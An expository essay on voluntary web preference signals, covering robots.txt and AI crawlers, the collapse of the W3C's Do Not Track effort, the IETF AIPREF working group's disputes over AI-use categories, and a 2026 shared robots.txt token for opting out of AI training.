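Training data is valuable, and a company that trains a model on a page doesn't have to send the page any visitors. Hardie points out that a generative model produces new text, which may replace the work it was trained on. The developer may also need to copy each page only once, so a site owner who discovers the crawler and blocks it can protect future pages but can't get back the ones already copied.

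Breaches are also harder to prove. A website's operator can see in its logs that a crawler fetched an excluded page. But if the text turns up in a model's output, the developer may have got it from an unrestricted copy on another site. In terms of the compliance condition, the forbidden use is worth more, and developers have less to fear from detection and blocking. Even so, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) reviews studies suggesting that the major AI crawlers generally obey the file.

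A crawler can also obey robots.txt and still not do what the website's owner wants, because the file governs only whether a page is fetched, not what happens to it afterwards. Koster saw an early form of this problem in 1996. Some owners who used Disallow to keep a page out of search results still wanted crawlers to read it and follow its links, just without indexing it.

The gap matters much more with AI. Google trained models on pages it had gathered for search, so, as Hardie notes, many sites that had opted in to search had in effect opted in to training too. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away the data its crawler, CCBot, collects, and AI companies often use it. A site that admits CCBot to help researchers therefore also supplies AI developers, even if it blocks their own crawlers.

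The companies responded by giving website owners more names to block. OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot in August 2023. Google followed with Google-Extended, a name that a site can put in robots.txt to keep its pages out of AI training and some related uses while staying in Google's search results. It has no separate crawler, and Google decides which uses the name covers. Hardie writes that, at least for a time, Google kept using search data for its AI-generated search answers.

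Other companies added names of their own. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reproduces part of the file from the health site Healthline, which disallows GPTBot, Applebot-Extended, anthropic-ai, Bytespider, CCBot and ClaudeBot in separate groups. The video company Vimeo disallowed GPTBot everywhere except its blog and several marketing sections, evidently because it saw some benefit in OpenAI reading those.

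Per-robot rules, which Koster found little used in 1996, are now routine for news publishers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compiled a list of 63 names connected with AI services and found that reputable news sites mention 15.5 of them on average. One site blocked 54. Publishers rarely use path rules for these crawlers. When a reputable news site names an AI crawler, it bars that crawler from the entire site 98.4 percent of the time.

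Such a list takes work to maintain and is always out of date. When a company launches a crawler under a new name, the crawler follows the rules for the general group, which most sites leave open for search engines. A single name for AI training by any company would remove much of this work.

Many people who publish online can't edit robots.txt, because each site has only one such file and on a large platform, the platform controls it. In 1996, when this mostly affected people who shared a university or company server, Koster called it the most painful operational problem with his design. Today the platform's owner may also be training its own AI model.

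A site can avoid the chore by excluding every crawler and then admitting a few search engines by name. But this also shuts out archives and new search engines that the owner may never have considered. In *The googlebot monopoly*, Luu objected to sites that admitted only Google's crawler. Luu added in 2021 that some rival search engines had reportedly begun to ignore robots.txt as a result.

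## Why Do Not Track failed

Advertising companies that honored the Do Not Track (DNT) setting in browsers had to give up information they made money from, whereas search engines that followed robots.txt mostly gave up things they could easily do without. By the end of 2012, all the major browsers could send DNT requests. The W3C worked on DNT for more than seven years, but most websites still ignored it.

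### A one-character request

When a browser asks a server for a page, it sends several lines of text called headers. Turning on Do Not Track adds one more. Fielding and Singer (2019), in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, give this example:

```
GET /something/here HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
DNT: 1
```

A Do Not Track (DNT) header of 1 means the user doesn't want tracking, and a 0 means the user allows it. If the user hasn't chosen, the browser sends no DNT header. The browser sends the header to the website and to any advertising network that supplies part of the page, and each recipient decides what to do. The header blocks nothing, so a network that ignores it gets the same data it would have received without it.

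The W3C divided the work into two specifications. Fielding and Singer's defines the header and the site's reply, which can state that the site doesn't track, that it does, or that it is disregarding the request. They left it to others to define what a site must do to comply. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) gives one such definition.

The Do Not Track rules depend on whether the user meant to deal with the company. A newspaper site that receives DNT: 1 may still record what a reader does there and choose its ads accordingly. An advertising network on the newspaper's pages may not connect that visit with the same reader's visits to other sites, unless the reader consents or the network permanently removes everything that could identify her. The network may keep some data for billing, security and debugging, and to limit how often she sees the same ad. A company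 that disregards the signal must say so and give its reasons in its privacy policy, but this duty applies only to companies that adopt the specification.

### The advertisers' pledge and Microsoft's default

In 2007 ten consumer groups called for a Do Not Track list modelled on the US Do Not Call registry for telemarketing. Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, traces the Do Not Track header to a prototype that three security researchers built in 2009. One of them, Christopher Soghoian, later wrote that the header took only minutes to program, and that the hard part was deciding what advertising networks should do when they received it. According to Hoyt, Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari added the setting between January and April 2011, and Chrome added it in November 2012.

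The W3C's working group first met in September 2011, when regulators in Washington and Brussels were already pressing for a standard. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, promised to add browser signals to its opt-out programme and expected to finish within nine months.

On 31 May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send DNT: 1 by default. *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy* (Microsoft, 2012) argued that people should start with privacy and then choose to share data if they wanted personalised ads. It also admitted that there was no agreed way for websites to respond to the signal, and that Microsoft itself did not yet respond to it.

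The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, objected the same day. Its president, Rothenberg (2012), pointed out in *"Do Not Track" Set to "On" By Default in Internet Explorer 10* that the February promise covered only people who had "affirmatively chosen" to use the signal. In June the working group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. In August Lynch (2012), Microsoft's chief privacy officer, announced a modified plan in which Windows 8 would turn DNT on for people who accepted "Express Settings" during installation and let those who picked "Customize" turn it off.

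Roy Fielding, who worked at Adobe and co-edited the header's specification, thought this still broke the rule. In September he changed the standard configuration of Apache, the server software then used by about 60 percent of websites, to delete the DNT header from Internet Explorer 10's requests. The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012) quotes his explanation that the signal protects nobody unless recipients believe "it was set by a real human being". He accused Microsoft of knowing that websites would ignore a false signal, which would leave its own users without a working one.

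James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argued with Fielding on the working group's mailing list, in an exchange preserved in a reply from Wiley (2012) of Yahoo. Grimmelmann said that the group had only ever agreed on an ambiguous text, which settled simple cases but not this one, and that a clearer draft would expose how much members still disagreed. Resnick would probably have called such an agreement a settlement rather than a consensus. Grimmelmann also warned that a website might mislead consumers if it claimed to honour DNT while its server quietly discarded some of the signals. According to PPC Land, Apache's developers disabled the new rule after a month, and Microsoft gave up its default in April 2015.

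### Can a default express a preference?

Fielding and Singer kept the ban on defaults in their final text. A browser must not send a preference until the user chooses one, unless choosing that browser already implies it, as with their invented examples SuperDoNotTrack and UltraPrivacyFred. If every copy of a browser sends a 1, the header identifies the visitor's browser but not the visitor's preference.

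Microsoft could answer that the absence of a signal was no better a guide to what users wanted. Lynch's *To Track or Not to Track* cites a Pew survey in which 68 percent of respondents were "Not OK" with targeted advertising. A browser that sent no signal formally expressed no preference, but companies were free to treat this as permission where the law didn't require consent. Going by the survey, treating it as permission would misrepresent more people than sending a 1 would.

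The advertising industry could cite people's behaviour instead of surveys. By April 2013 fewer than 2 million people had used its own opt-out programme, in a country of more than 300 million, and the programme's supporters said that visitors often decided to keep targeted ads once they understood them. Critics thought the programme was confusing, and users had to opt out again whenever they deleted their cookies. Neither number is a good measure of what people wanted, because answering a survey takes almost no effort and opting out took more.

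A site operator also couldn't tell whether an individual visitor had chosen the setting, because a 1 chosen by a person looks the same as a 1 inserted by software. Shane Wiley told the group that adding the header took 13 lines of code, and that antivirus programs, browser add-ons and Wi-Fi routers were doing it. In July 2013 the IAB's Mike Zaneis reported that 20 to 25 percent of his members' users were sending the signal, and expected the share to approach 50 percent soon. Wiley mentioned predictions above 80 percent. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked whether anyone had published evidence for such claims, and the group's chairs concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear.

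Zaneis also said that the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out from targeted ads, but that the rising numbers had made this "no longer tenable".

### What counts as tracking

By then the group had to choose between two drafts. The co-chairs, Matthias Schunter of Intel and the law professor Peter Swire, explained their choice in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on "What Base Text to Use"* (2013). The memorandum defends their own decision, but it quotes both camps at length.

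Suppose a woman who has turned on Do Not Track reads a car review on one website and a hotel review on another. The same advertising network supplies ads to both sites and recognises her browser by a cookie with the number 1234. The two drafts gave the network different instructions.

The chairs' version, known as the June Draft, defined tracking as keeping or using, after the page loads, any record that can be tied to a particular user or device. The ad network could keep some records for purposes such as security, but it couldn't build a profile of the user or use one to pick ads for them. Even for the permitted purposes, it had to avoid unique identifiers like cookie 1234 if alternatives were "reasonably available".

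The advertisers' version covered only her browsing history, meaning the addresses of the pages or sites she had visited. The network could delete those addresses and keep a set of scores under cookie 1234. In Wiley's example, the scores were 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for someone likely to buy flowers. The network could then keep showing her ads based on the scores. To stop that, she would have to find the industry's separate opt-out page.

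People in the group summed up the argument as "Do Not Target" against "Do Not Collect". The industry had been willing to stop targeting, though it now wanted to handle that outside the signal. It was never willing to stop collecting data, and its representatives said they needed detailed records to detect fraud, prove that ads had appeared, and satisfy auditors, in some cases for up to seven years. They called cookies the building block of their business and wouldn't commit to unspecified replacements. David Wainberg of the advertising company AppNexus argued that the June Draft didn't address any specific problem and would hurt small publishers without a matching gain in privacy. Alan Chapell feared that it would favour large companies that people visit directly, because they could keep collecting data on their own sites.

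The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was mainly concerned with collection. It argued that governments can demand stored data, that companies change their policies, and that users can't rely on promises to delete data or make it anonymous. Checking that a company isn't collecting data is also easier than checking what it does with the data afterwards. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that deleting page addresses didn't solve the problem, because a company could keep a precise description of each page, and the page's content is the sensitive part. Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair, objected that companies could announce that they complied with DNT while still profiling people and showing them targeted ads, a weaker standard than the industry's existing opt-out.

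One attempted compromise came in 2012, when participants from the EFF, Mozilla and Stanford proposed cookies that would place each user in a group of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, so that advertisers could target the group without identifying anyone in it. Industry members were open to targeting groups but insisted on keeping cookies unique to each user, and the proposal failed.

On 15 July 2013 the chairs chose the June Draft over the advertisers' text. They reasoned that under the advertisers' text a DNT signal would change neither targeting nor collection, so that text didn't do enough to count as Do Not Track. The group's rule was to prefer the option with the "least substantiated objections", and W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2017) still contains it. The rule is close to Resnick's test for rough consensus.

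By that test the decision looks right, but it did little for adoption. Supporters of the advertisers' text had warned that few companies would implement the June Draft. The chairs replied that Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla all backed it. But browser makers only had to send the signal. The advertising networks would have to obey it and lose money by doing so, and they mostly preferred the advertisers' text. Thaler and Aboba had described this split between burden and benefit five years earlier.

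### Walkout, poll and closure

The DAA left the group that September. In its letter, which AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits 'Do Not Track' Group* printed in full, the DAA complained that after two years the group had defined neither "tracking" nor the harm it wanted to prevent. The DAA thought that the W3C was built for technical questions and had strayed into public policy. It also accused Swire of abandoning the agreed procedure, and quoted an opponent on the privacy side, the Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer, who had resigned in July and called the group's way of working "the absence of process". The IAB and some other trade associations stayed for the time being.

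The W3C then polled the participants on whether to continue. Between 18 September and 9 October, 43 people answered and 66 did not, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt*. Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End* reports that 20 backed disbanding the group and 22 opposed it. Both advertisers and privacy advocates voted to stop. The chairs' preferred plan, to finish a basic version and return to the hard questions later, had less support, with 18 in favour and 24 against.

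As the work continued, the Network Advertising Initiative announced in *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C "Do Not Track"* that it was leaving too. It said that the group had shrunk from nearly 70 participants to barely a dozen, and that the chance of wide adoption was "remote at best". Its own members were among the companies that would have had to adopt the standard, so their decisions would partly determine whether that forecast came true.

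The remaining members finished both texts. The header specification became a Candidate Recommendation in August 2015, and the compliance specification followed in April 2016. Under its 2017 charter, the group no longer planned to prescribe how websites should respect the signal. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. Jia (2019), who sent the notice on the W3C's behalf, explained that "adoption has not proceeded". Both documents became Notes, which carry no endorsement from the W3C's members.

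Apple removed the setting from Safari two months later. So few people sent the header that it helped trackers recognise those who did. SC Media's *Mozilla retires 'Do Not Track' option from Firefox browser* reports that Firefox, the first browser to offer the setting, dropped it in version 135.

### Which explanation fits the record

Websites had clear instructions for complying with DNT from 2016 on, but almost none used them. Companies that stopped honouring the signal blamed the lack of an agreed meaning. Twitter did so in May 2017, and Reddit's privacy policy said that no accepted standard existed. But Twitter had honoured DNT since at least 2013 (Perkins Coie, 2013), when the dispute over its meaning was at its worst, and it stopped a year after the W3C published a detailed compliance text. Both final W3C specifications contain the same definition of tracking, although PPC Land writes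 that the group never resolved what the term meant. They define it roughly as collecting data about a person's activity across different companies' sites, or using that data outside the setting it came from. The group settled on this definition only after the DAA had walked out, so it had little support among the companies that would have had to follow it.

The argument about defaults also fits the dates poorly. Firefox and Safari left the signal off until the user turned it on, and most websites ignored their users' requests too. Little changed when Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in Internet Explorer in 2015. In November 2018 DuckDuckGo, which makes privacy tools, found that about 23 percent of American adults had the setting switched on. Internet Explorer's default had been gone for more than three years by then, so many of them had presumably chosen it.

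The best evidence for blaming Microsoft is what Zaneis said about his members. Without the default, the DAA might have kept its February 2012 promise, and people who turned on DNT might have stopped seeing targeted ads, which would have been a modest success. But advertisers lose the same income whether a person or software turns on the signal. An arrangement the industry could accept when under 1 percent of Americans opted out would probably have come under strain at 23 percent, even if every request was sincere.

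The remaining problem was that networks faced no penalty for ignoring the signal, which would have been enough to make Do Not Track fail by itself. In terms of the compliance condition, the forbidden use was worth a great deal, and almost all the deterrents were close to zero. Users couldn't see what a network did with their data on its own servers. A network that ignored the header lost no access, because the browser still loaded its ads and accepted its cookies. Few people had heard of most of these companies, so they had little public reputation to lose. Grimmelmann's warning even suggests that the law could discourage compliance. A company that promised to honour DNT and slipped up could be accused of deceiving consumers, while one that had promised nothing ran no such risk.

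A norm of restraint can survive without a penalty for breaking it. Congestion control has, but its default setting made computers limit their own traffic. Microsoft's default just made browsers send a request not to be tracked, and only the advertising networks could set their servers to comply. A few companies did honour the signal without any penalty, and Medium and Pinterest were still doing so in July 2020, but they were exceptions.

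Legislation was the most obvious way to penalize companies for ignoring Do Not Track, but Congress never passed any. The US Federal Trade Commission said in March 2012 that a Do Not Track system should be enforceable. Senator Jay Rockefeller reintroduced a bill in 2013, and Perkins Coie thought that a collapse at the W3C could revive such efforts. Senator Josh Hawley introduced another bill in 2019, which had made no progress a year later. The threat of a law may have helped persuade advertisers to make their promise in 2012, since they made it alongside the White House and the Commission. But the lack of a law can't explain the failure by itself, because search engines followed robots.txt for decades without one. A law would also have needed a definition of tracking, though a legislature can impose one on companies that have quit negotiations. Some laws now do this for Global Privacy Control,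 a later and similar signal.

Browser makers could also have penalized the networks that ignored the request by blocking them. Privacy Badger, a browser add-on, did this on a small scale. It blocked third-party domains that seemed to be tracking the user and unblocked any that published a promise to respect DNT. Hoyt found that few advertisers made the promise, which isn't surprising when they stood to lose only the add-on's users. The large browsers eventually restricted tracking for everyone, Firefox in September 2019 and Microsoft's Edge in January 2020, without asking the networks for any promise. Brookman, by then a co-chair, had warned in 2013 that browsers would do this if the talks failed, and that trackers would respond with methods that users could neither detect nor control.

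## The IETF working group on AI preferences

The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) on 7 January 2025, almost six years after the W3C closed its Do Not Track group. AIPREF is trying to agree on a few standard words, so that a website could refuse AI training with one statement instead of listing dozens of crawlers in robots.txt. The group has missed two deadlines, mostly because its participants can't agree on what the words should mean.

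### What the charter asks for

Under the charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the working group is to develop a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to web content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. The charter excludes work on technical enforcement, checking the identity of crawlers, registries of preferences, and auditing AI training.

These exclusions fit the IETF's usual refusal to police how people use its standards, but they leave the group little influence over the compliance condition. The group can lower C, the cost of obeying, by defining a common format. Auditing and crawler identification could raise p, the chance of detection, and enforcement could raise A, the loss of access, but all three are outside the group's scope.

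Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair the group. According to the IETF's record of its history, the group originally had until 31 August 2025, less than eight months, to send both main documents to the steering group.

### Attaching a preference to a page

One of the two documents, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), adds a new kind of line to robots.txt. Gary Illyes works at Google and helped write the robots.txt RFC, and Martin Thomson works at Mozilla. Here is an invented file that uses their syntax:

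```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y, search=y
```

A crawler first checks the Allow and Disallow lines to see whether it may fetch a page, as it does now. It then looks for the Content-Usage line with the longest matching path. This site's owner welcomes search engines everywhere outside /drafts/ but allows AI training only on the press releases. Pages under /drafts/ have no usage preference, since crawlers aren't supposed to fetch them.

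A server can also send a preference with the page, in a header such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. If the header and the file disagree, the stricter preference applies, whereas Allow applies when Allow and Disallow rules tie.

New preferences don't apply to copies a crawler has already made. The crawler follows the robots.txt file that was current when it fetched the page, so a new refusal takes effect only if the crawler fetches the page again.

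The format is also strict. If the owner types `Train-AI=n` with capital letters, or puts the n in quotation marks, the crawler must treat the preference as unknown. The other document, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), lets each company decide what to do about an unknown preference. A company may therefore treat a mistyped refusal as permission, just as many companies treated a missing Do Not Track header as permission.

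### From London to a failed last call

Most of the group's arguments have been about the vocabulary. Thomson edits it with Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank whose proposal the group took as its starting point. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) recounts the summer of 2025 from the editors' point of view.

The July 2025 draft had five nested categories. The outermost, Automated Processing, covered almost any computer analysis of a page. It contained Search, AI Use and AI Training, and AI Training included a narrower category for models that generate text, images or other content. In June, Keller had argued for an outer category because EU copyright law has a similarly broad one for text and data mining. According to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), he warned that without it, European copyright holders couldn't use the vocabulary and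 might turn to another.

A smaller design team met in London on 17 and 18 July and spent most of its time on AI Use. This category covered giving a page to a trained model as input, known as grounding or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example when a chatbot looks up a news story to answer a question. Some participants thought the category was so broad that it would let publishers restrict things readers have a legal right to do, such as making an accessible copy. They also feared that lawmakers would later make the preferences binding. Others answered that publishers want to control the uses it covered and expect to earn money from them. The editors kept the category. Open Future thought the group was close to consensus but admitted that the discussion had been rushed.

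When the whole group met in Madrid on 21 July, it hoped to finish in August with something "good enough to be shipped quickly", according to the session's minutes, IETF's *AI Preferences*. But the argument over AI Use continued on the mailing list. On 8 August the chairs wrote that they saw no path to consensus on AI Use in the foreseeable future, and told the editors to remove it for the time being.

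In early September they issued a two-week last call on the remaining text. Eric Rescorla, an internet security veteran, objected on the IETF list that the draft sorted uses by technique, while website owners care about results. He imagined an AI system that trains on only a few pages and stores the rest, then retrieves what it needs to write an answer. Website owners would be no happier with this than with ordinary training, but the draft wouldn't count the use of the stored pages as training because they never change the model.

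Rescorla suggested classifying uses of a page by their effect on the website. Indexing is at one end because it directs people to the page, and substitution is at the other because it gives them something they can use instead. Summaries fall in between, since they partly replace a page but often link to it. New work that competes with nothing in particular, such as a short program an AI had helped him write, also falls in between. He conceded that these categories would probably be harder to define precisely.

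In less than four hours, Nottingham turned the message into eight numbered issues for the group to answer, as Resnick says a chair should do with objections. On the last day of the call, Chris Needham of the BBC told the IETF list that the draft wasn't ready either. He wanted a category for grounding, and he thought the definition of search was loose enough to include AI-written answers with links. Publishers need to appear in search results, so they would have to allow those answers too.

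Needham and Rescorla agreed that Automated Processing was too broad, and both wanted to delete a list of good reasons, such as research and accessibility, for ignoring a preference. Needham wanted to repair the categories, but Rescorla wanted different ones. The last call failed, and on 23 September the area director moved both deadlines back by a year.

### Starting again

The group met in Zurich from 30 September to 2 October and presented the results in Montreal in November. The slides for the Montreal session open with the admission that the work "turned out to be pretty difficult". The editors had learned that participants did not agree on what search is, and that search engines both use AI and train it as part of their normal operation. A website owner who refused all AI training might therefore be asking search engines to stop ranking the site's pages.

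In Zurich the group had tried to get around this with a category called AI Output, which was close to Rescorla's suggestion. A company could process a page internally however it liked, and the preference would apply only to what came out. But it was unclear whether output meant what a person sees or anything that leaves the company's system, and how a company that had used a page internally could keep it from influencing the output. The slides also included the unanswered question of what test could determine compliance.

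Keller and Thomson's December 2025 version dropped both AI Output and Automated Processing. It kept only two categories, search and the production of "foundation models" (the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots). In the IETF minutes from March 2026, Nottingham says the group has removed many of the contentious terms, and the chairs describe their goal as a "Minimum Viable Product". Nottingham also says the group makes progress at its meetings but little between them.

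At a three-day meeting in Toronto in April, the chairs used several informal polls, as they would a hum, to pick a text to start from. *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (IETF, 2026) records a strong preference for a broad definition of training that covered every kind of AI model. The group had already agreed to drop the word "large", since nobody could say how large a model had to be. In another poll, 75 percent wanted to drop a rule limiting search engines to showing verbatim excerpts, because it would have ruled out translations and text-to-speech.

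These decisions were preliminary, and the one on training didn't last. Keller and Thomson's version of 19 August limited the training category to models that generate content, and its only categories were still training and search. The group met again a week later, and version 08, dated September 2026, brought back AI Use, thirteen months after the chairs had removed it.

### The September 2026 definitions

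| Category | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training (`train-ai`) | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | Training a model that people use only for other tasks, such as sorting or scoring |
| AI Use (`ai-use`) | Giving a page to a generative model as input | Pages that the user provides directly, and anything that counts as training |
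| Search (`search`) | Using a page in an application that mainly selects pages and sends people to them, with a link and any excerpts that help them judge relevance | Summaries |

An "asset" is any digital file or stream of data, and learned parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The search category overrides the other two, so if a website allows search but refuses training, a search engine may still train a model on its pages, provided it uses the model and its results only for search.

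The group has not formally agreed to any of this. A note at the top of version 08 says that the contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", and a second note above the definitions repeats the point. Training and search are the closest to agreement. Both come from texts that the Toronto meeting chose as starting points, though the editors have since reworked them. The group has not chosen a starting text for AI Use.

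Keller and Thomson write that the categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes". This fits a search listing, but nobody outside a company can watch it change a model's parameters. The definition of training also depends on what people later do with the model. In Toronto some participants worried about a bait-and-switch, in which a company trains a model to classify pages and then uses it to generate text. Under version 08, the model would count as generative once the company used it this way, but the company would already have trained it on the pages.

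### One recipe, seven uses

Suppose a food blogger publishes a recipe for plum cake. She wants search engines to list it but doesn't want AI companies to use it, so she attaches `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. Version 08 would treat the following uses of her page differently.

| What happens to the recipe | Category | Her preference |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a chatbot on it | AI Training | No |
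| An email company trains a spam filter on it | None | Not stated |
| A search engine trains its ranking model on it | Search | Yes |
| A search engine lists it with a link and a short excerpt | Search | Yes |
| A search engine gives it to a model that writes a summary above the results | AI Use | No |
| A reader pastes the text into a chatbot and asks for half the quantities | None | Not stated |
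| A reader gives the chatbot the page's address and asks the same thing | Undecided | Undecided |

The summary may hurt the blogger most, because a reader who gets the ingredients and oven temperature from the search page has no reason to visit her site. In Toronto, participants cited data suggesting that crawling for grounding was replacing search traffic, and complained of "Frankenstein recipes" that AI systems had combined from several sources. The August version had no category for this use, so the blogger could have refused training and allowed search without expressing any preference about summaries.

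Summaries are also easier to detect than training. The blogger can search for plum cake and see whether her recipe turns up in the answer, but she can't look inside a model. AI Use would therefore let publishers make a request and sometimes check whether it was followed, which may be one reason they care about AI Use so much.

The two chatbot requests at the end of the table look almost the same to the user, but in one the user supplies the text, and in the other the chatbot's operator has to fetch the page. The draft exempts pages that the user provides directly, but the group hasn't settled whether giving a page's address counts as providing it. If it does, a chatbot may use any page that a user names, which some participants in Toronto feared would let people get around a site's controls. If it doesn't, a blind user who asks an AI tool to describe a web page would be going against the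 publisher's wishes whenever `ai-use` was set to n.

EDRLab, which develops technology for digital publishing, says that a person who supplies a document is arguably in control and responsible for it. That would be a reason to let the software ignore the publisher's preference. But Adobe's image generator Firefly checks preferences even when the user supplies the document, because its professional customers want to avoid legal trouble. On 31 August, Nate Hake, a blogger, opened a discussion of what "directly provided by the user" means, and in October he asked the IETF list why the group was protecting such uses at all.

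### What each side wants

Publishers want to stay in ordinary search results even if they refuse other uses of their content, and they want a say over grounding. Open Future reports that many rightsholders think training has already done its damage, and see more leverage in controlling access to the pages that AI systems need to fetch now. Needham wrote that a vocabulary without a grounding category "does not meet publisher needs". He worried about lost traffic, and also that AI answers would attribute to the BBC mistakes its journalists had never made.

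According to Open Future, leaving grounding out would largely match the positions of AI developers. Opponents of including it proposed on the mailing list that the first version be limited to training. They argued that as more software uses AI, a preference about AI Use would give publishers control over nearly everything people do with a web page. They also argued that calling it only a preference was no protection, because an EU code of practice already showed how a regulator could turn such a signal into a duty. Open Future, which is on neither side but employs one of the editors, thought the breadth of the category was a real problem but that leaving it out could undermine the credibility of the whole effort.

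Search companies also argue that "currently there is no non-AI search", as one participant put it in IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026). Only the output distinguishes a classic results page from an AI answer. The same participant doubted that a search engine would maintain an older system for websites that object to the new one, and expected it to stop indexing their pages instead. Publishers fear this outcome. Under the compliance condition, access is something a crawler's operator might lose, but here the website could lose access to the search engine's users, so even stating a preference is risky.

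More careful drafting can't fully resolve this. Even with a precise definition of summaries, the group would have to decide whether a publisher may refuse them without losing its search listing, and either answer costs someone money. The Do Not Track group had the same difficulty with "tracking".

### Who isn't in the room

AIPREF is as open as any IETF working group. The Madrid minutes describe participants from several fields, including "content holders" and "AI builders". People from Google, Mozilla, the BBC, Microsoft and Comcast have contributed. But the group met in London, Madrid, Zurich, Montreal and Toronto within ten months, and its mailing list had 1,589 messages by early November 2026, which is a lot for a librarian or a lone programmer to follow.

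In November 2025 Farzaneh Badii, Lila Bailey and Jo Levy submitted an Internet-Draft, *AI Preferences Signaling*, which argues that publishers and AI developers dominate the discussion, while researchers, disabled people, archives and small developers come up less often. Yet the IETF has a document, written by Nottingham, that says the internet is for its end users.

They argue in part that whoever sets a preference may have no right to decide. A social media platform, for example, may set one preference for the work of millions of people. A website can also try to restrict public-domain texts, facts, or research that copyright law allows. The recipient must then work out whether the restriction has a legal basis. Google can pay lawyers to do this, while an open-source developer or a university library may just avoid the material. If so, a voluntary signal would restrain cautious institutions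 more than the companies it is aimed at.

Their evidence of harm is weaker. They report that the 2024 End of Term Archive, a project to save US government websites, couldn't crawl some of them because of defences meant for other bots. That is a real loss, but those defences were technical barriers, whereas an archive is free to disregard a preference. The example supports their argument only if archives feel obliged to follow preferences. The Internet Archive's decision to stop following robots.txt suggests that at least one doesn't, though smaller archives may be more cautious.

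Their draft expired in May 2026 without the group adopting it, but version 08 of the group's own draft meets some of their concerns. It leaves out non-generative tools such as spam filters, exempts text that users supply themselves, and allows search engines to translate excerpts or read them aloud. It no longer lists acceptable reasons for ignoring a preference. Some participants in Toronto had wanted to keep that list to reassure libraries and universities, but others replied that the IETF should not write exceptions into what would look like a licence. The draft now states only that recipients can choose whether to follow a preference, with no guidance on when they should ignore one. Badii was still raising accessibility on the mailing list in November 2026.

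The working group missed its second deadline in August 2026. In October, four companies announced a shared way for websites to opt out of AI training. The attachment draft was still with the working group in late November, and Nottingham had begun asking participants about a possible meeting in February 2027.

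## The shared AI training opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, while AIPREF's drafts were still unfinished, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt instruction for refusing AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had posted the specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley, 2026), that day. It is an individual Internet-Draft that the working group had neither considered nor adopted.

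### A name for a use

A group of rules in robots.txt normally starts with the name of a crawler. Kelley puts a policy token there instead, a name that stands for a use of the content, whichever company is behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
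```

Suppose the food blogger puts this in her robots.txt, and an AI company wants to know whether she objects to training on two of her pages. Only the Disallow rule matches /recipes/plum-cake.html, so she is against training on the recipe. Both rules match /press-kit/biography.html, and as in any robots.txt file, the rule with the longer path applies. The Allow path has 11 characters and the Disallow path has 1, so she is in favour of training on her biography.

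"Disallow" here restricts only what a company does with a page after downloading it. Moon (2026), in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, described the signal as one that "blocks scraping for AI training", but a crawler can respect it and still download the page for another use, such as a search index. Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, adds that the draft lets private agreements override the preference, so a newspaper that has sold training rights to one developer can still refuse all the others.

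Software that reads robots.txt can already find a group of rules by name and compare paths. RFC 9309 allows names made of letters, hyphens and underscores, and the opt-out token contains nothing else, so a company's software can look it up the same way it looks up a crawler's name. The working group's attachment draft instead adds a new kind of line, Content-Usage. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's parser drops lines it doesn't recognise. Websites could publish Content-Usage lines now, but crawlers would skip them until their owners rewrote the software.

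The lookup does need one change, which is to turn off the fallback to the group marked with an asterisk. A crawler normally uses that group when it finds none under its own name, but under Kelley's draft the asterisk never matches the token. Even a website that tells every crawler to stay out has therefore expressed no preference about training. A company that forgot to turn off the fallback would misread old rules about crawling as refusals of training.

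### What each company promised

None of the four companies honoured the signal on the day of the announcements. They have also attached different conditions to it.

| Company | Start date | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training, and also grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI unless the site names Google-Extended separately |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only; grounding has its own setting |
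| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | None given | Training, as the draft defines it |

Anthropic's commitment was easy to miss because the company seems to have published no blog post like the others. Kelley wrote to the working group's mailing list that afternoon that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". Rijo found the message, but Sasson wrote that the company had announced nothing.

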